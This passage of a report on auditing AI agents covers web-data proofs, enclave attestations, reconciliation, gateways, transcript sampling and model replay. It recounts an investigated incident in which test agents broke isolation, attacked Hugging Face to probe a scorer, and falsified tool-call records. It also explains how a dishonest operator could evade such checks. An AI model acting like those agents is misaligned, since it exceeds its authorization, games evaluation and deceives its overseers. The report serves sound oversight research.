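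Small numbers show how the split works. Let G be a public point on an elliptic curve, as in the Pedersen commitment, and let the secrets be 4 for the server, 3 for the shop and 5 for the auditor. The server receives 3·G + 5·G = 8·G and computes 4 × 8·G = 32·G. The shop can compute 3 × 4·G = 12·G and the auditor 5 × 4·G = 20·G. Their shares add up to 32·G, but neither has the total. (This is the version for one common type of TLS encryption. Another type uses a single key for both encryption and tags, so the two sides split that key.)

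The auditor also chooses the form of the request, such as "all refunds for order A-20417", and the shop fills in only its login details. Otherwise, the shop could send a genuine reply about a different order. A revealed fragment also has to come from the right place in the reply, because the shop could reveal a look-alike field instead.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues reported that the handshake took 2.85 seconds and the request took 2.52 seconds over a long-distance connection. Proofs for their three sample applications took another 3 to 13 seconds.

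### Current speeds and deployments

TLSNotary, an open-source project, offers both a split-key protocol and a faster proxy mode. Its *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) explains that in proxy mode the traffic passes through the auditor's computer, which records it but can't decrypt it because the shop holds all the keys. Afterward, the shop proves in zero knowledge that its keys belong to the recorded handshake and that those keys encrypted the recorded data. The shop can't substitute a false reply because the auditor has the encrypted original.

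TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives these average times for a request of 1 kilobyte and a reply of 2 kilobytes:

| Simulated connection | Split keys | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fiber | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

The project measured its own software on a fast desktop computer. The split-key method uploads about 30 megabytes before the handshake, which accounts for most of the difference on slow connections. If the shop proved 3,000 refunds one at a time over fiber, the split-key method would take 3 hours and upload about 90 gigabytes, while proxy mode would take 50 minutes.

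Proxy mode requires the extra assumption that nobody can redirect the auditor's connection to a fake server. The payment company also sees the auditor's network address instead of the shop's and may block it. TLSNotary therefore recommends split keys when the stakes are high.

With either method, the auditor should take part in the session directly. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that people can rely on such a proof only if they trust the verifier that witnessed the session, contrary to the common belief that anyone can check it later without trusting anybody. If the shop hired that verifier, the two could vouch for a session that never took place.

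*πCreds* (2026) reports that several systems of this kind are in production. TLSNotary has released a first beta and says its software is used in real deployments. PSE, the research group behind the project, plans to release a production-ready version in the second half of 2026, but work on the newer TLS 1.3 is on hold, according to the roadmap in PSE's *TLSNotary*. For now, the shop can't use TLSNotary with a payment company that accepts only TLS 1.3.

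TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) describes how one prominent user, Peer, moved its payment checks from a proxy system to an enclave at Amazon. Peer is a protocol for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, and the move cut the time from about 30 seconds to under one. TLSNotary promotes the competing approach and admits that it isn't neutral, but it concedes that the enclave makes a false confirmation harder to forge. It objects on privacy grounds because the enclave receives the user's login and the whole decrypted reply. It also points out that the 30 seconds came from an older proxy system.

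Another advantage of an enclave for the refund is that, as *πCreds* notes, a single attestation can cover both fetching data and running a model on it. The shop could have one program fetch the payout record from the payment company and check the conversation for the customer's confirmation.

### Binding an attestation to a proof

The shop could also use an enclave only to read the amount, and a zero-knowledge proof to show that it is within the limit. If it simply sends the attestation and the proof side by side, someone could replace one of them. In August 2026, Gopalakrishna proposed a way to bind them to each other. (Of the five earlier systems in Gopalakrishna's comparison, four don't address source integrity and one relies on a trusted recorder.)

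An approved program in the enclave reads the amount and commits to it. The attestation includes a hash of the commitment, the rule's name and version, the nonce and the order's reference. The prover then computes the proof's challenge by hashing inputs that include a hash of the attestation.

The attestation has to identify the commitment. Otherwise, the shop could let the approved program read the true figure, 81,450, and then send the attestation with its own commitment to 18,450. Including the attestation in the proof wouldn't prevent this, because the shop could make the proof after receiving the attestation.

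The proof has to include the attestation. Otherwise, someone could pair a valid proof with an attestation from a different program that attests to any commitment it receives. The gateway might miss the swap because it checks the program's measurement only if the governance team has registered an approved one. Including the attestation makes the old proof fail when the attestation is swapped. Anyone who knows the amount and the commitment's random number could still make a new proof, so these values should stay inside the enclave. For catching a false amount, the attestation's link to the commitment matters more than the proof's link to the attestation, provided the auditor also checks the measurement.

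Both documents must use the same nonce. With separate nonces, someone could combine a fresh attestation with an old proof that is still valid.

Gopalakrishna tested the construction only against a mock attestation authority, whose signing key anyone can derive. The tests show that the software accepts matching pairs and rejects faulty ones, but they don't show whether it is secure against someone who controls the machine. In an early version, every proof failed whenever the registry had no approved measurement, and the developer found the error only by running the whole system. Real hardware would add several kilobytes to the evidence, and every new build of the program would need a newly approved measurement.

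The construction also doesn't certify what the program read. An Amazon Nitro enclave has no network connection of its own, so all its data comes through the host computer, which could supply a false payout record. Gopalakrishna proposes that the program open a TLS connection that ends inside the enclave, and that the measured code specify how to recognize the real payment company. The host could then delay or block the data but not alter it. Gopalakrishna has not yet built this arrangement.

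### Finding actions that nobody recorded

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs of web data to authenticate an AI agent's calls to outside services. Authenticated calls typically took less than three times as long as ordinary ones, and the researchers built a trading agent that proves each of its decisions. But the party running the agent can still withhold results or show only the favorable ones. The shop, for example, could prove the payout of 18,450 cents and omit the other payout.

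Sahu notes that a hash chain can support the claim that nobody has altered a log since it was written, but not the claim that the log contains everything the agent did.

In Jing and Qi's zk-MCP, one of the two agents in a session supplies the message counts and hashes for its own audit. The auditor accepts these if the proof is valid, so the agent could drop a message before computing them, or invent a whole session, and still pass. The auditor could ask the other agent for its hashes and compare the two lists, which would expose a missing message unless both agents left it out.

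Numbering the actions is an easy way to expose missing records, as long as unrecorded actions get numbers too. If the payment company numbers every refund from the shop's account, a record that jumps from 7,311 to 7,313 shows that one is missing. Numbers assigned by the shop's own recorder would never show a gap, because it numbers only the refunds it records. As with a hash chain, the auditor also needs to get the latest number from outside the shop. Otherwise the shop could cut off the end of the record without the auditor noticing.

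Receipts from both sides give more detail. The shop's recorder signs a receipt when it sends a refund call, and the payment company signs one when it pays. If both include the same refund number, the auditor can match them:

| Shop's receipt | Payment company's receipt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18,450 | 18,450 | The record is correct |
| 18,450 | 81,450 | The shop's record is false, or the amount changed on the way |
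| 18,450 | None | The payment failed or is still pending |
| None | 18,450 | The refund bypassed the shop's recorder |
| None | None | No refund took place, or it used another channel |

The auditor doesn't need every receipt to notice a problem. They can begin by comparing the shop's totals for the day with the payment company's, a routine accounting check called reconciliation. Suppose the shop's record for the day contains 3,000 refunds worth 120,000 euros:

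| What happened | Payment company's count | Payment company's total |
|---|---|---|
| The record is correct | 3,000 | €120,000.00 |
| One refund was 81,450 cents instead of 18,450 | 3,000 | €120,630.00 |
| The agent sent a second refund of 18,450 cents | 3,001 | €120,184.50 |

The count alone would not reveal the false amount. Even both figures together may not reveal errors that cancel out, such as an invented refund of 184.50 euros that hides the unrecorded one. Comparing the refund numbers as well would reveal the invented entry. The two sides also have to agree on when the day ends, and the auditor shouldn't rely on the shop's clock because, as Sahu warns, the time in a receipt is only the signer's claim.

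The auditor must get the payment company's figures in a form that the shop can't change undetected. The company can send them directly to the auditor or sign them, or the shop can use a web proof to show what the company's server sent. For a web proof, the auditor would fix the request as "all refunds on October 5" so that the shop couldn't filter the list. The shop could then prove the count and the total without showing the customers' names.

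Reconciliation is much weaker when the operator owns the tool. If the agent sends emails through the shop's own mail server, both sets of receipts come from the shop. Comparing them can still reveal a faulty agent or recorder, but a dishonest shop can make them agree.

### Making the gateway the only route

Reconciliation would find the second refund the next day, after the customer had the money. A gateway that refuses refunds without valid evidence can prevent the second refund, but only if the agent has no other way to pay. Gopalakrishna requires the software between the agent and the systems it acts on to block governed actions by default, because requiring a proof doesn't protect a payment system that also accepts calls without one.

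To meet this requirement, the shop could give the payment company's access key only to the gateway and remove the agent's login for the staff website. The payment company could also refuse refund requests that don't come from the gateway. The auditor can check whether a refund request that bypasses the gateway fails, and shouldn't accept a network diagram instead. Gopalakrishna ran a similar test on the program that makes the proofs. Connections to it failed with the network restriction in place and succeeded without the restriction.

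A busy shop might run several gateways. Each one then has to send a signed receipt to a common log, because a compromised gateway could otherwise approve a refund without recording it.

An outside auditor also has to consider who runs the gateway. If the shop does, its staff may be able to take the access key and issue refunds directly. The payment company is better placed to run it, because it can both refuse payments and count them. But no customer gets a refund while the gateway is down.

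### Channels outside the recorder

All these methods cover only actions that pass through something that records them. The payment company's count includes refunds made on the staff website because they still go through the company. It doesn't include refunds made through a second payment company, by bank transfer or from an account the auditor doesn't know about.

The auditor therefore needs a list of everything the agent can use to affect the world, including its tools, passwords, network access and the people and other agents it can ask for help. The shop usually supplies this list, so the auditor needs to check it too. Bank statements can reveal an undisclosed payment account, and the agent's network settings can show which outside services it can reach.

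Some routes involve no payment. If the agent emails the customer a voucher for 184.50 euros, or persuades a colleague to send a new lid as well, the payment company's count will still match the shop's record.

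## When does someone have to read transcripts, and how many?

If the refund agent persuades a colleague to send a new lid on top of the refund, the only trace may be in the transcript. An attested checker could look for cases like this, but only if its developer thought of them, and somebody has to find out how often the checker is wrong. For both reasons, a person has to read some transcripts. The auditor can choose them at random or because something about a refund looks suspicious.

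### Opening transcripts at random

A random opening could work like this:

1. Each evening, the shop commits to all of the day's transcripts and sends the auditor the commitment.
2. The auditor checks that every refund on the payment company's list has a transcript, then draws some at random.
3. The shop hands those transcripts to a reader whom both sides trust. The reader checks that they match the commitment and reads them.
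4. The reader tells the auditor which refunds broke the policy, without passing on the conversations.

The shop has to commit to its transcripts before the auditor chooses which ones to read. Suppose 30 of the day's 3,000 refunds lacked the customer's confirmation. A sample of 299 would contain about three of them, and a shop that knew the sample in advance could add "yes, please refund me" to those three conversations. After committing, it can't change any transcript unnoticed. It could still falsify transcripts beforehand, but it would have to falsify all 30 because it doesn't know which ones the auditor will draw. This works only if the draw is unpredictable. If the auditor picks every tenth refund, the shop knows in advance which transcripts to falsify. If the shop can't produce a transcript, the auditor should count it as a bad one, because otherwise the shop could withhold the transcripts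 that lack confirmation.

The chance of finding a fault follows from a short calculation. If a share *b* of the transcripts is bad, a randomly drawn one is good with probability 1 − *b*, and *k* of them are all good with probability (1 − *b*)^*k*. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad transcript is therefore

1 − (1 − *b*)^*k*.

For *b* = 1% and *k* = 299, this is 95%. The formula treats the draws as independent, so it slightly understates the chance when the sample is a large part of the whole. At two minutes per transcript, reading 299 takes about ten hours.

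Readers also miss things. If a reader notices only a share *s* of the faults, *b* in the formula becomes *s* × *b*. The table shows the chance that 299 openings reveal at least one fault:

| Bad transcripts among 10,000 | Reader notices every fault | Reader notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 78% |
| 10 | 26% | 14% |
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad transcript among 10,000, even a reader who never misses a fault would have to read 9,500. If the fault occurred once in every 10,000 conversations and an auditor read 299 of each 10,000, it would take 23 rounds to have an even chance of finding one case, and by then the fault would have happened 23 times. That may be acceptable for a wrong refund of 20 euros, but not for an agent that sends a customer list to a stranger. Sampling works for frequent faults, but an auditor who relies on it to find rare, serious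 ones will usually find nothing.

A clean sample can also leave many bad refunds undetected. After finding no faults in 299 transcripts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% are bad, which could still mean 30 bad refunds a day. If the auditor notices only half of the faults, the limit is 2%, or 60 a day.

### Opening transcripts for a reason

For rare faults, the auditor does better to follow clues. The two sides can agree in advance on events that oblige the shop to show more:

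| Trigger | Example | What the auditor could ask for first |
|---|---|---|
| A failed check | The receipt says 18,450 cents and the payment company says 81,450 | The payment company's reply to the call |
| A high-stakes call | A refund of more than 400 euros | The customer's request and confirmation |
| An abstention | The attested checker answered `unclear` | The messages it couldn't interpret |
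| A complaint | The customer says they wanted a new lid | The whole conversation |

The auditor can often start with a small part of the transcript, because restoring the missing evidence fixed most of the failed judgments in Sheshanarayana and Goli's experiments. A refund's amount can also trigger a transcript review, even when the amount is hidden. The shop can prove that each ordinary refund is at most 40,000 cents without revealing the amount, and open the transcript of any refund that lacks this proof.

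Reading transcripts that a checker has flagged uncovers more unconfirmed refunds than reading at random, even when the checker is inaccurate. With Llama Guard 3's error rates, a checker would flag roughly 343 refunds, 16 of them unconfirmed. A random sample of 343 transcripts would be expected to include only three or four. But the checker would miss another 14 unconfirmed refunds, and nobody would read those transcripts because nothing triggered a review. A dishonest shop that knows the triggers can also keep its refunds at 399 euros to avoid them. The auditor should therefore also read a random sample of the refunds that triggered nothing, which would show how much the triggers miss.

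Investigating a serious incident requires more than one transcript. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people and whether particular training runs caused the behavior. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower investigations could provide the basic facts sooner.

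### Running the model again

A reader can judge whether a refund was right, but can't tell whether the model the shop named wrote the call. The shop might have switched to a cheaper model, or an employee might have edited the amount. To test this, someone can rerun the named model on the recorded input and compare the results. This takes about as much compute as the original run, far less than a cryptographic proof.

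The results don't always match, even when everyone is honest. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the operator has to record the random seed and settings, or switch the randomness off. Even then, rounding differences remain, because the order of the calculations can depend on how many requests a server processes together. Occasionally these differences change which token the model picks, and the rest of its output then continues from different text.

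How much this matters depends on the model and the service. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, measured the share of characters that matched when nine models from seven providers repeated their answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 98.7% and Kimi K2.5 only 16.9%. Zhou also cites Karvonen and colleagues, who found more than 98% of tokens identical when they fixed the sampling settings, and EigenAI, a system that reproduced its outputs exactly on a fixed type of graphics processor. An operator who controls the hardware can probably make replay work well, but one who rents a model is limited to what the provider offers.

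In Zhou's replay test, each agent has a certificate with a stated level of reproducibility. If the level is exact, any difference counts as a violation. If it is statistical, the share of matching characters has to reach a threshold. If the certificate includes no guarantee of reproducibility, the test is inconclusive.

The weak point is the threshold, which Zhou sets at 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose. Zhou claims that outputs from different providers match far less than that, but the average match between providers in the same paper is 0.114, above the threshold for prose, so a substituted model could often pass. Zhou later replaces the single threshold with four measures of similarity and flags an output that falls short on any of them. Similarity is still the wrong standard for a refund, because changing 18450 to 75000 alters only four of the call's roughly 120 characters and leaves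 a match of almost 97%. The auditor should compare the order number and the amount exactly and tolerate differences only in the note. If an exact field differs, several more runs can show whether the model sometimes produces the recorded value or never does.

Replaying a sample gives the same kind of assurance as reading one. Zhou inverts the detection formula to show that if a substituted model passes *n* random replays, it fails on at most 1 − α^(1/*n*) of all requests, with confidence 1 − α. At 99% confidence, this limit is 37% after 10 replays, 4.5% after 100 and 0.9% after 500. As with reading, the shop must not know in advance which calls the auditor will replay.

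A replay also needs genuine input. The shop could invent a conversation in which the customer confirms, run the right model on it and pass every test. Zhou's design requires the sender of each message to sign it, so the agent can't make up its own input, but few customers sign their chat messages. Chains of agents have the same problem. If one agent summarizes the conversation for a second agent that issues the refund, replaying the second agent doesn't show whether the summary was faithful.

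Whoever runs the replay has to see the input, so the shop would need a trusted party or an enclave here too. A successful replay, like a proof of a model run, doesn't show that the refund was right.

### What reading added in the Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case of outsiders reading closed transcripts is from August 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

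OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the team had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

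OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the period and agreed with the team on seven questions, which excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether the company's planned remedies would work. The team couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, so a replay was impossible. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the team paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. The team also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected its judgment in drafting and editing.

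A record of actions would have shown that the agents broke into another company and searched its private data, but not why. After reading the agents' reasoning, the team concluded that most were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. A company that saw only the actions would probably guess that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, and it might then secure the answers but keep assigning impossible tasks.

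The reasoning also showed what the agents knew. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," so the attack wasn't a misunderstanding about permission. An action record would show that no agent alerted a human, but the reasoning also showed that hardly any had considered it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that had.

One weakness of the evidence about motives is that it depends on the AI reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, which labeled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled about 60% as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' work. The team had no time to check these labels in detail, but found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The team also noted that the model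 might have misled them, since other copies of it had joined the attack.

The investigation also shows why an operator shouldn't choose the sample. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team traced a random sample of the agents' messages to their senders and found that most agents who had sent attack-related messages were missing from this set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. METR doesn't suggest that OpenAI hid anything. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team then drew 100 messages at random and linked 99 to an agent in the enlarged set.

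The team discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own records only when it had the larger set. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had made a tool call appear to return or do something it hadn't. An earlier AI search for deception had found none of this, and the search designed for it still missed a case the team knew about. All the falsifications the team found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. An auditor who can read every transcript may therefore still need the payment company's records.

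### Embedded evaluators

Such investigations begin after something has gone wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the pledges may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

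Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm it pays directly and already has a joint business group with. A group of evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said the team has six members and expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the volume of documents.

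OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to a CNBC report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

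Few results have been published so far. METR's list of publications up to November 5 includes reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and the test of OpenAI's monitoring system. METR had already published reviews and tests of this kind before the September pledges, so the new ones are little evidence of what the new access will add.

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and publish. The shop's auditor can ask for firmer terms, in a contract that settles, before anyone opens a transcript, who draws the sample and who pays the reader. The contract should also guarantee the reader's right to report what the shop refused to show.
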